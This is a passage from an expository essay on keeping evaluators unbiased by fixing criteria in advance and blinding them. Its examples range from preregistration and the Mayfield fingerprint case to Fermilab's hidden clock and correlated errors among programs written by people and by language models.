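An employer has to look at applicants to choose between them, and a judge has to read an answer to grade it, but both can set their criteria beforehand. This prevents the candidate from influencing what the criteria are. It is easier to arrange than hiding the candidate, since the candidate can stay in full view, but it is also weaker, because someone who has fixed the criteria can still apply them generously.

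### Hiring criteria that follow the applicant

In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked participants to evaluate an applicant for police chief. The applicant had a man's or a woman's name, and was either streetwise or well educated. Participants changed their view of what the job required, but didn't think that a man was tougher or better educated than a woman with the same file. They rated education as more important when the male applicant had it than when he lacked it, and made no such adjustment for the woman.

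In another experiment, the discrimination disappeared among participants who committed to the hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender. Uhlmann and Cohen concluded that the shifting criteria helped cause the bias and were not just an excuse for it. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) had earlier reported six studies in which people similarly justified biased choices by appealing to more acceptable criteria.

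The hiring result has not held up well. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, repeated the first police chief experiment in 2020 with a much larger sample. Male evaluators slightly favored the woman, by 0.13 standard deviations, and the applicant's gender had no overall effect on the criteria. Of 194 scientists who forecast the outcome, 184 had expected men to favor the man. Participants who considered themselves especially objective did shift the criteria, but in the woman's favor. This suggests that people may shift criteria toward whichever applicant they prefer, though it is only one of many results in the study.

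Tierney and colleagues think participants may now recognize such experiments and try not to look sexist, or attitudes may have changed. They didn't repeat the commitment experiment, so the finding that matters most here rests on one small study from 2005.

*Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019) provides better evidence for committing to criteria first, using a different task. Participants evaluated two studies comparing day care with care at home, one that assigned children at random and one that matched similar children statistically. Participants who read the results first tended to reject the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs. Others had to say which method they considered more valid before they saw any results, and their prior beliefs no longer predicted their ratings.

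Tierney and colleagues reanalyzed these data and found that ratings followed what people believed about child care rather than what they hoped was true. So an expectation may be enough to bias an evaluator's criteria, even if the evaluator has no favorite. That makes the result more relevant to a language model, which could expect an answer to be right without having a stake in it.

### Choosing the analysis after seeing the data

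Scientists can bend their criteria in a similar way when they analyze data. Suppose the shop tries a new shipping notice, and the notice has no effect on sales. An analyst looks at the results, sees a larger difference among new customers than among returning ones, and reasons that a notice would matter more to new customers. The analyst then runs a single test, on new customers only.

When there is no real effect, a test at the usual threshold gives a false alarm 5% of the time. But this analyst would have tested returning customers if the larger difference had appeared there, and would have found an equally good reason for doing so. The true rate of false alarms is therefore $1-0.95^2$, or 9.75%. With five groups to choose from it is 23%, and with ten it is 40%.

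Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this *The garden of forking paths* in a 2013 paper. They stress that the researcher may run only one test and may have had the hypothesis in advance. Let $y$ be the data and $T(y;\phi)$ the test result when the researcher makes the choices $\phi$, such as which customers to include. An ordinary p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no effect:

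$$P\big(|T(y';\phi)|\ge |T(y;\phi)|\big)$$

Here $y'$ stands for other data that the study might have produced, and $\phi$ stays the same throughout. If the choices depend on the data, different data would have led to different choices, and the right calculation is

$$P\big(|T(y';\phi(y'))|\ge |T(y;\phi(y))|\big)$$

The researcher usually can't do this calculation, because nobody knows what choices they would have made with data they never saw. *Preregistration* avoids the problem by fixing $\phi$. The researcher posts the hypotheses, design and planned analysis in a dated record before collecting or looking at the data. In a *registered report*, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan.

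### Heart trials before and after registration

From 2000, researchers running large drug trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had to declare in a public registry which outcome they would use to judge whether the treatment worked. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 30 trials published before that year with 25 published later. The share that showed a significant benefit on the main outcome fell from 57% to 8%.

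The later trials also measured different outcomes, but sorting the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's list by type of outcome shows that this doesn't explain the fall. Many of the earlier trials used outcomes such as blood pressure or artery width, which are easier to improve than survival.

| Main outcome | Benefit, before 2000 | Benefit, 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, heart attacks and similar events | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
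| Other measures, such as blood pressure | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |
| All trials | 17 of 30 | 2 of 25 |

Selective publication is also an unlikely explanation, since nearly all trials of this size are published. But none of the earlier trials were registered in advance and all of the later ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same pattern. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new drug to help. The institute also became more closely involved in designing the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the fall.

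Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the declared one. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, about half of the trials could have reported success, which is close to the earlier rate. The figure comes from the later trials alone, so it doesn't depend on what changed in 2000. It shows how often investigators could have chosen a more favorable outcome, but not how many of the earlier investigators did.

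### Registered reports

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

Many of the registered reports repeated earlier experiments, perhaps because someone doubted the results, but leaving those out raises the share only to 50%. The two groups could also differ in other ways, since Scheel and colleagues found the ordinary papers by searching for a phrase about testing a hypothesis and didn't match them to the registered reports by journal or topic. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, on topics as similar as possible. The registered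 reports again supported fewer of their hypotheses.

The available evidence suggests that lower quality does not explain why registered reports find less. In *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (Center for Open Science, 2021), registered reports outperformed comparison articles when other researchers reviewed both on 19 criteria. However, the comparison was observational, and the center promotes the format.

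A registered report both fixes the analysis in advance and guarantees publication. The 96% must be partly due to failed studies that never appeared in a journal, and fixing the criteria would not get those studies published. The gap between 44% and 96% therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of fixing the criteria alone.

Ordinary preregistration is a better guide to the effect of fixing criteria in advance, because it doesn't guarantee publication. It seems to make much less difference. Across 193 preregistered psychology studies, an average of 69% of the results were positive, compared with 68% across 193 related studies without preregistration. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, but adjusting for this didn't reveal a difference. The percentages aren't fully comparable, because only planned hypotheses were counted for the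 preregistered studies, while nearly every result in the paper was counted for the others. Even so, a large effect of preregistration should have shown up.

### Vague plans and unreported changes

Preregistration may achieve so little partly because many plans don't commit the researcher to much. O'Mahony cites a study in which people tried to count the hypotheses in preregistered plans, and their agreement was as low as 14%. If readers can't tell how many predictions a plan makes, they can't tell whether the results confirmed them. A rubric that asks for a "clear" notice has the same weakness, even if it was written before anyone saw the candidates.

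Researchers also depart from their plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports an analysis of 92 preregistered studies that led to published papers. Only 15 of the studies followed their plans completely. Many departures are sensible, for instance when a measuring device breaks or a planned test doesn't suit the data. The count doesn't separate these from changes made to preserve a favored result. Readers can tell them apart only if the researchers say what they changed and why, or if somebody compares the paper with the plan.

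That comparison led to a prominent retraction in 2024. The year before, John Protzko and colleagues had published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, in which four laboratories discovered new effects and repeated one another's experiments with a high rate of success. They credited practices that included preregistration, and said they had preregistered the project's own analyses. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer examined the records and found no plan for the analyses behind the claim in the title. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper, and also said in its notice that the researchers had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data.

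The researchers acknowledged that the statement about preregistration was wrong. Several were well-known advocates of the practice, so familiarity with it evidently doesn't prevent such errors. The project did have dated plans for individual experiments, so a reader who saw that plans existed but didn't check what they covered would have had no reason to doubt the paper.

### When the plan itself is wrong

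Some critics object that preregistration addresses the wrong problem. Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that a statistical test is informative only if it follows closely from a theory, and that announcing the test in advance doesn't strengthen that connection, so a researcher can preregister a guess, confirm it and learn very little.

The objection is right that a plan can't correct a mistaken idea. If someone misreads the shop's rule, committing to that reading only preserves the mistake. But a good theory doesn't stop a researcher from choosing among analyses afterwards, so there is reason to use both. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* (Haeffel, 2022) recommends registered reports together with better theories and experiments that test rival theories against each other.

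Commitment may even help with theories indirectly, by making failures harder to explain away. Ebersole also gave people difficult anagrams and asked them to predict their scores, either before or after the task. Those who "predicted" afterwards came closer to their actual scores than those who had committed in advance. The people who had committed in advance revised their opinion of their verbal ability more.

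### Bids for public contracts

Under European procurement law, setting criteria after seeing the bids is a legal problem, because a public authority could choose a standard that suits a favored company. In *Lianakis* (2008), the Greek municipality of Alexandroupolis invited bids for a planning project. Its notice listed three criteria in order of priority: the experience of the bidder's experts, its staff and equipment, and its ability to finish on time. While evaluating the bids, the committee weighted these criteria at 60%, 20% and 20% and worked out how to award points within each.

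The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an authority may not set weights and subsidiary criteria at this stage if the bidders didn't know of them beforehand. Part of its reasoning was about fairness in preparing bids, since a company that knew experience would count for 60% might have written a different bid. The rule therefore protects bidders even when the committee has no favorite.

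In *Dimarso* (2016), a Flemish authority had announced that quality and price would count equally in a contract for a housing survey, without saying that its committee would rate quality only as high, satisfactory or low. The court held that an authority doesn't have to publish its scoring method, but the method must not alter the published criteria or their weights. To avoid any risk of favoritism, the authority must in principle settle the method before opening the bids, unless it can show that this was impossible.

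A scoring scale can change the outcome even if the weights stay fixed. If a committee rates every bid "high" for quality, price alone decides the contract, although quality officially counts for half. The same can happen with a rubric if the grader fixes the points for safety advice in advance but decides what counts as safety advice only after reading the answer.

### Records, specific plans and departures

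A dated record is useful only if it also shows what its author had seen by that date. Tierney and colleagues registered their reanalysis of the child care data after the data existed, and said so in the paper. The registration shows that they settled the plan before running the analysis, but readers have to consider that the data were available. For an AI judge, the relevant date is when the candidate, or the plan for it, first entered the context of whoever wrote the criteria.

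The plan also has to be specific enough that someone else could apply it. It should state the criteria and weights, what counts as meeting each criterion, and what to do in awkward cases, such as an answer that gives the right warning for the wrong reason. Two graders who haven't discussed the plan can test this by applying it to a few spare answers. If they often disagree, the plan leaves too much for the grader to decide after seeing the candidate.

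Graders should still be able to change the criteria after seeing an answer, because criteria drift sometimes reflects real learning. If a grader learns of the danger of chlorine from the shower answer, they can add a criterion, mark it as an addition, give the reason, and report the score with and without it. They then need to grade any other answers to the same question on the new criterion too, since applying it to only one candidate could determine which answer scores higher.

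The heart trials handled unplanned findings in much the same way. Investigators could still report the 12 benefits on other measures, and a later trial could test them, but those benefits no longer counted as success on the declared outcome.

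## Hiding the answer from the examiner

An examiner who has fixed the criteria in advance, as researchers do in preregistration, can still misread the evidence as meeting them. A fingerprint examiner may know how many features two prints must share, yet see a feature in a blurred print only because the suspect's print has one in the same place. Laboratories can guard against this by withholding the suspect's print until the examiner has finished reading the blurred one.

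### The Mayfield case

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, and an FBI computer search returned 20 possible matches. An FBI examiner decided that the print belonged to one of the 20, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner and a unit chief agreed, and the FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6. A court-appointed expert also agreed on May 19, the same day the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield from jail the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on May 24.

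The US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) examines how four experienced people made the same mistake. It was partly bad luck. Examiners compare the points where a ridge in the skin ends or splits in two, and ten of these points were arranged similarly on both men's fingers. The computer search made such a coincidence more likely, because it picks the most similar prints from a database of millions, and Daoud's prints weren't in the database.

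Bias then made the prints seem even more alike. The first examiner charted 15 points that the crime-scene print seemed to share with Mayfield's, but five of them had no match on Daoud's finger. The Office of the Inspector General and its consultants concluded that the crime-scene print by itself gave little or no support for those five. The examiner had apparently seen them there because they were in Mayfield's print.

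The computer search recorded how the examiner read the print before he saw Mayfield's. He had marked seven points for the computer to search on. During the comparison he changed the type or position of five of them, which brought them closer to Mayfield's print. Daoud's fingerprint later showed that the examiner's first reading had been right for four of those five.

The examiner told investigators that he didn't consider his original markings when he compared prints, so he never had to ask why his first reading had been wrong. No FBI rule required him to. If he had kept that reading, he would have had to explain several differences from Mayfield's print, and under FBI rules a single difference without a valid explanation ruled out an identification.

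FBI policy also required a supervisor's written approval for any identification based on fewer than 12 points. The ten real similarities alone would have needed that approval, but the additional points raised the count enough to avoid it. The Office of the Inspector General doubted that this review would have caught the error, since the supervisor would probably have been the unit chief, who agreed with the identification.

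The examiners also relied on much smaller details, such as pores and the shapes of ridge edges, and none of these matched Daoud's finger. The unit chief considered one pair of dots "very persuasive". The dots appeared in a rolled print of Mayfield's finger, but not in a flat print of the same finger from the same day. The first examiner said he hadn't looked for details this small until he began the comparison.

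Because the true source became known, investigators could check each reading against Daoud's finger, which is rarely possible in casework. The record was still incomplete, since an examiner may notice points without marking them for the computer. Hiding Mayfield's print at first would not have removed the ten real similarities. The court's expert later said that eight matching points had strongly influenced him, and most of those were among the ten. So an examiner with an honest record of the first reading could still have wrongly matched the print to Mayfield, but would have had more reason to doubt the match.

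### Recording the first reading

The Office of the Inspector General recommended that examiners record the features of a crime-scene print, where feasible, before comparing it with anyone's. The record should give the location of each feature and its type, if the examiner can tell. Features the examiner finds only after seeing the suspect's print should count for less.

Most database searches don't lead to an identification, so completing a full record for every search would waste much work. The Office of the Inspector General suggested a compromise in which the examiner looks briefly at the candidates first. If one seems promising, the examiner puts that print aside and completes the record before making a full comparison. This saves time but gives up some of the protection, because the examiner has already glimpsed the print that might bias the reading.

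Researchers have used the same order in experiments. In *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations*, examiners first saw only the crime-scene print, marked its features and judged whether it was good enough to use. They then saw a second print beside it and marked where the two agreed or differed. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison*, studied how the markings change between these two stages.

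A lot of data is available for such questions. *Data on the interexaminer variation of minutia markup on latent fingerprints* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2016) describes markings by 170 volunteer examiners, who each examined 22 pairs of prints from a pool of 320. The 3,740 examinations include markings from both stages.

A count of changes doesn't measure bias directly. Seeing a clear print can help an examiner recognize a faint but real ridge ending in a blurred print, but it can also lead the examiner to imagine an ending that isn't there. Examiners might also change some markings just from reading the same print twice. An average of 12 people marked each crime-scene print, so when one examiner added a feature late, researchers can check whether others had noticed it from the start. A feature that nobody marks until they have seen the clear print is more suspicious.

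### Linear sequential unmasking

*Linear sequential unmasking* turns this order into a general procedure, in which an examiner receives information one piece at a time. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI Laboratory's greater emphasis on a linear approach was partly a response to the findings about Mayfield. For a fingerprint, the procedure works like this:

1. The examiner receives the crime-scene print without any suspect's print, and without information that is irrelevant to the task.
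2. The examiner marks the print's features, and the laboratory keeps the record.
3. The examiner receives other relevant information in a planned order.
4. The examiner sees the suspect's print and makes the comparison.
5. The examiner may revise the first reading, but only within limits, and has to record every change.

The last step limits changes to the first reading, so that an examiner can correct an honest slip but can't reread the whole print to suit the suspect. A laboratory could, for example, allow changes only to features that the examiner had marked as uncertain. Anyone reviewing the case can then see which similarities rest on the first reading of the crime-scene print and which rest on changes made after the examiner saw the suspect's print.

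An expanded version of the procedure covers other kinds of expert judgment. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, it presents the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. A handwriting expert studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting, and a pathologist examines the body before learning other facts about the case. The criteria for ordering information can conflict. A suspect's fingerprint is objective and highly relevant, but it is also the evidence most likely to bias the reading, so someone has to decide which criterion matters more.

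One objection is that examiners lose useful context. Someone who touches a plastic bag often leaves two overlapping impressions, because the bag bends. An examiner who doesn't know a print came from a bag could mistake the resulting distortion for a real difference between two fingers.

The procedure mostly delays relevant information instead of removing it. The examiner can learn early what type of surface the print was on, because that helps in reading the print and gives no hint about whose it is. The examiner sees the suspect's print later. The procedure permanently withholds information that has no bearing on the comparison, such as a suspect's religion. The FBI Laboratory didn't know that Mayfield was a Muslim when it first identified him, but its examiners found out in the following days or weeks. The Office of the Inspector General thought that knowing this probably contributed to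 their failure to properly reconsider the identification when the Spanish police disagreed.

Context can also lead examiners to explain away differences. The upper left part of the crime-scene print plainly didn't match Mayfield's, and the FBI examiners attributed this to a second touch. The evidence for a second touch was mixed at best. Controlling the order in which examiners see information can't prevent this kind of mistake, so the Office of the Inspector General also recommended that examiners be as certain of such an explanation as of the identification itself.

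The reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Sometimes examiners can recognize a real feature only after seeing the suspect's print, and a rule that gives late discoveries less weight will then undervalue good evidence. The rule leads to a few more missed matches in exchange for fewer false ones.

### Hiding the first examiner's conclusion

The first examiner's conclusion can bias a second examiner, as can the suspect's print. At the time, the FBI's second examiner knew that a colleague had already declared a match. Some of the outside experts who reviewed the Mayfield case thought this had biased the second opinion, but the Office of the Inspector General found too little evidence to conclude that it had. The second examiner had declined to be interviewed, and FBI policy hadn't required him to write down his reasons.

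An FBI review team proposed hiding the first examiner's conclusion from the second examiner in one verification per laboratory report. The second examiner would receive decoy prints along with the real pair, and in up to 10% of these packages no prints would match. The Office of the Inspector General pointed out that an examiner could tell which verification was blind and be careful only with that one. It suggested including non-matching pairs in a small share of all verifications, so that the second examiner could never assume that a colleague had found a match. It also said that the first examiner shouldn't choose the decoys.

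### Two ways to measure the effect in clinical trials

Medical researchers have studied the effect of blinding across hundreds of trials. An *assessor* in a clinical trial judges how each patient is doing, for example whether a wound has healed. A blinded assessor examines the patient without knowing which treatment the patient received. Blinding an assessor is therefore more like having someone review a program without knowing who wrote it than like having them write tests without seeing the program.

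Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors had both judged the same outcome. The two groups of assessors saw the same patients, or nearly the same. For each group, the researchers calculated the odds ratio, which is the odds that treatment failed in the patients who received it, divided by the odds of failure in the comparison patients. An odds ratio below 1 favors the treatment. They then compared the two results:

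$$\text{ratio of odds ratios}=\frac{\text{odds ratio from unblinded assessors}}{\text{odds ratio from blinded assessors}}$$

On average, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the one from blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so the treatments looked better to people who knew who had received them. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and blinded assessors count 40 unhealed wounds among treated patients and 50 among the others. The odds ratio is 40/60 divided by 50/50, or 0.67. If unblinded assessors judge only 10 of the 200 patients differently, counting 30 and 50, the odds ratio is 0.43, and dividing 0.43 by 0.67 gives 0.64.

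In the real trials, too, a few misjudged patients were enough to produce the bias. Reclassifying about 3% of patients would have removed it in a typical trial. Where the data allowed a comparison, the two kinds of assessor agreed on a median of 78% of patients. High agreement between two reviewers therefore doesn't rule out a bias that matters.

| | Failures recorded by blinded assessors | Failures recorded by unblinded assessors | Difference |
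|---|---|---|---|
| Treated patients | 649 | 421 | −35% |
| Comparison patients | 686 | 563 | −18% |

Unblinded assessors were more generous to both groups, but especially to the treated patients, and that difference made the treatments look better than they were.

The results varied a lot. Unblinded assessors gave the more favorable result in 15 of the 21 trials. In every trial, the blinded and unblinded assessments may also have differed in other ways, such as when they took place or who made them. Most of the trials tested surgery or another procedure, and most of the outcomes required judgment. The bias seemed larger for the most subjective outcomes, but this could be due to chance.

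Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, found no such bias on average. They used 142 meta-analyses, each combining trials of similar treatments, with 1,153 trials in total. In 397 trials with subjective outcomes, they compared trials with blinded and unblinded assessors within the same meta-analysis. The average ratio was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), and it didn't clearly depend on how subjective the outcome was.

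Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared two judgments of the same patients within each trial, while Moustgaard and colleagues compared results between trials. Trials with blinded assessors differ from other trials in many ways that could change their results. For example, they were more likely to have complete data and to hide from recruiting staff which treatment the next patient would get.

Moustgaard and colleagues would expect such differences to make blinding look more important than it is, since careless trials tend to exaggerate benefits. But the differences could also make blinding look less important than it is. Some trials admit a wide range of patients and do little to make sure they follow the treatment, which may make it less effective. If these trials also tend not to blind their assessors, a small benefit that the assessors exaggerate can look the same as a larger benefit measured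 by blinded assessors.

Suppose many patients in the imaginary trial don't follow the treatment, so 50 wounds in each group fail to heal. If unblinded assessors count only 40 of the treated patients' wounds as unhealed, the result will match that of the blinded trial in which 40 really were unhealed. But to hide the whole bias, the other differences would have to be about as large as the bias itself, on average across many treatments, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

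Other features of the comparison between trials tend to hide an effect. Assessors sometimes work out which treatment a patient received, and researchers may misjudge from a published paper whether a trial was blinded. The comparison included only meta-analyses that contained both blinded and unblinded trials, which leaves out fields where everyone considers blinding essential.

The two results conflict less than their averages suggest, because both intervals include exaggerations of 4% to 14%. Later reviews haven't settled the matter. The 2024 study *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared trials with one another and again found no average effect of blinding assessors, this time on reports of side effects. *The impact of blinding on trial results* pools earlier research and concludes that unblinded assessors "may" exaggerate benefits, based on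 comparisons between trials, and "probably" do, based on comparisons within trials.

The comparison within trials is better evidence on the narrower question of whether knowing the treatment can bias an assessor, because nearly everything else stays the same. The software experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues has the same advantage, since it kept the faulty programs the same. The comparison between trials is a reason not to assume that the effect is equally large everywhere. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding where feasible.

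### The hidden clock at Fermilab

Physicists often can't hide the data from analysts, but they can hide the final answer. The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, measured how fast the spin of a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, rotates in a magnetic field. An earlier measurement had differed from the theoretical prediction by 2.4 parts per million, so an analyst might hope to confirm that difference or make it disappear. Analysts choose which data to include and which corrections to make, and these choices could move a result by a few parts per million.

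The experiment measures a frequency, so the result depends on the clock that times the data. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026) explains that the collaboration set its master clock to a secret frequency between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz instead of the nominal 40 MHz. If $f$ is the clock's true frequency in MHz and the analysts assume 40, then

$$\text{frequency the analysts see}=\text{true frequency}\times\frac{40}{f}$$

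The analysts' answer was therefore too high by somewhere between 25 and 75 parts per million, a range about 20 times as wide as the disagreement with theory. They could still plot the data, test their methods and look for faults, but they couldn't tell whether a choice moved the result toward the prediction or away from it.

*Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022) reports that only two people, both outside the collaboration, knew the master clock's real frequency. The clock was in a covered, locked crate that members of the collaboration couldn't open. Fermilab scientists who didn't work on the experiment checked it every week, according to *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020). A second clock, also set to a hidden frequency, let the collaboration check that the master clock was stable without learning its setting.

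A second hidden offset, set separately in each team's software, kept the teams from influencing one another. Five teams analyzed the data for the final result. If they had seen one another's answers, a team with an unusual answer might have kept looking for mistakes until it agreed with the rest. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) describes the method used for an earlier result. Each team picked a phrase, and a program converted it into a random shift of up to about 24 parts per million in either direction without showing the team the number.

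The collaboration removed the offsets in stages. Each team first finished its analysis, including its estimate of the possible errors. For the final result, other people then reviewed the details. The teams then switched to a common software offset, also unknown to them, so they could compare answers. If two teams disagreed, they could look for the reason without knowing whose answer was closer to the theory. The collaboration removed the last offsets only after it had unanimously judged the analysis ready and decided to publish, so nobody could hold the result back because it was disappointing.

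The clock offset was also more secure than the software offset. The program always turned the same phrase into the same shift, so a determined team could probably have worked out its own software offset. The team still wouldn't have known the true result, because the clock setting was in a locked crate.

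## What hiding the answer cannot fix, and what it costs

Hiding a program from the tester stops the tester from copying its mistakes, but the tester can still make the same mistakes independently. Suppose the shop introduces coupons, and a customer uses one to take 10 off goods worth 55. Orders of 50 or more ship free, but the written rule doesn't specify whether to count the total before the discount (55) or after it (45). The owner means the total after the discount, so shipping should cost 5. A programmer who counts the full 55 makes shipping free. A tester who has never seen the program may read the rule the same way and expect shipping to be 0. The faulty program then passes, and the test will fail once somebody corrects the program.

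### Programs that failed together

Engineers once hoped that separate teams would rarely make the same mistake. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority output is used. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail on about three inputs in a million.

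In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

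Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number of shared failures expected if the programs had failed independently. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two had been independent, they would probably never have failed together.

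About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson didn't think any of the shared faults came from an unclear specification, since an earlier experiment had helped remove its ambiguities. The programmers tended to find the same parts of the problem hard. If so, clarifying the shop's rule on discounts would prevent shared mistakes caused by the unclear rule, but not those caused by the difficulty of the problem.

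Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They called the experiment's programming process casual, its testing inadequate and its problem too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own experiment, which found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A later study led by NASA, in which one of the critics took part, measured joint failures in 20 programs and again rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

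In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and a group of three voting programs on only 0.004%. They did not dispute that voting helped, but they objected to relying on it for extremely high reliability in systems such as airliners, where the predicted reliability depended on the programs failing independently. Their concern also applies directly to blind tests, because, as they wrote in their reply, people who construct test data will probably make the same common errors as the programmers. This was an inference, although they could cite a study in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind joint failures.

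### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. Two or more of the other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Some programs failed on exactly the same inputs even though different companies' agents had written them in different languages.

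The most common shared mistake was again in geometry. The task required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Another group of failures came from an ambiguity about how to compare angles when numbers are rounded. Ron and colleagues had used the 1986 specification word for word, so the specification may have been less clear than Knight and Leveson believed.

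Voting can't correct a mistake that two of three programs share, but it still lowered the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, so voting helped them much less than the overall figures suggest.

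### How often models make the same mistake

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Asking models to reason step by step, or to look for an unconventional solution, barely changed how much their failures overlapped. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, and these are the cases a tester most needs to get right.

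Models also share mistakes outside programming. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote may have done worse than the best model partly because weak models counted as much as strong ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain.

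Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how accuracy and similarity combine when two models separately judge the same false claim. If they accept it with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, then

$$P(\text{both accept})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the overlap due to shared tendencies. The same formula applies to a programmer and a blind tester who can each read a rule in only two ways. Suppose that the programmer misreads 10% of such rules, and that a tester who reads a rule correctly always writes a test that exposes the programmer's misreading.

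| Tester | Rules the tester misreads | Correlation with the programmer | Rules both misread | Programmer's misreadings caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes independent mistakes | 10% | 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| Same model family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| Different family, less accurate | 15% | 0.26 | 4.3% | 57% |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% | 71% |
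| Always reads a rule as the programmer does | 10% | 1 | 10% | 0% |

The error rates here are invented, but the correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured, 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 open models to read each model's judgment. Despite the lower correlation, pairing different families reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A tester from another family therefore helps only if it isn't much less accurate than one from the same family.

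A copy of the programmer's model in a fresh context is a blind tester because it can't see the code or the plan behind it. But it keeps the model's habits of interpretation, so it may be close to the last row of the table for any rule that the model always reads the same way. Shared misreadings may be one reason the blind tests in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues still missed three-quarters of the faults, although some of those tests also never used an input that would trigger the fault.

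Checking a model for contradictions doesn't solve the problem either. If a model is asked separately whether the order with the coupon ships free and whether the customer has to pay for shipping, and both answers are yes, one must be wrong. But a model that always uses the order total before the discount gives consistent answers and passes this check, even if the rule means the total after it. Disagreement between two testers is more useful. If one expects a shipping charge of 0 and the other expects 5, somebody should ask the owner what the rule means. If both expect 0, nobody has a reason to ask.

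### What a blind tester has to guess

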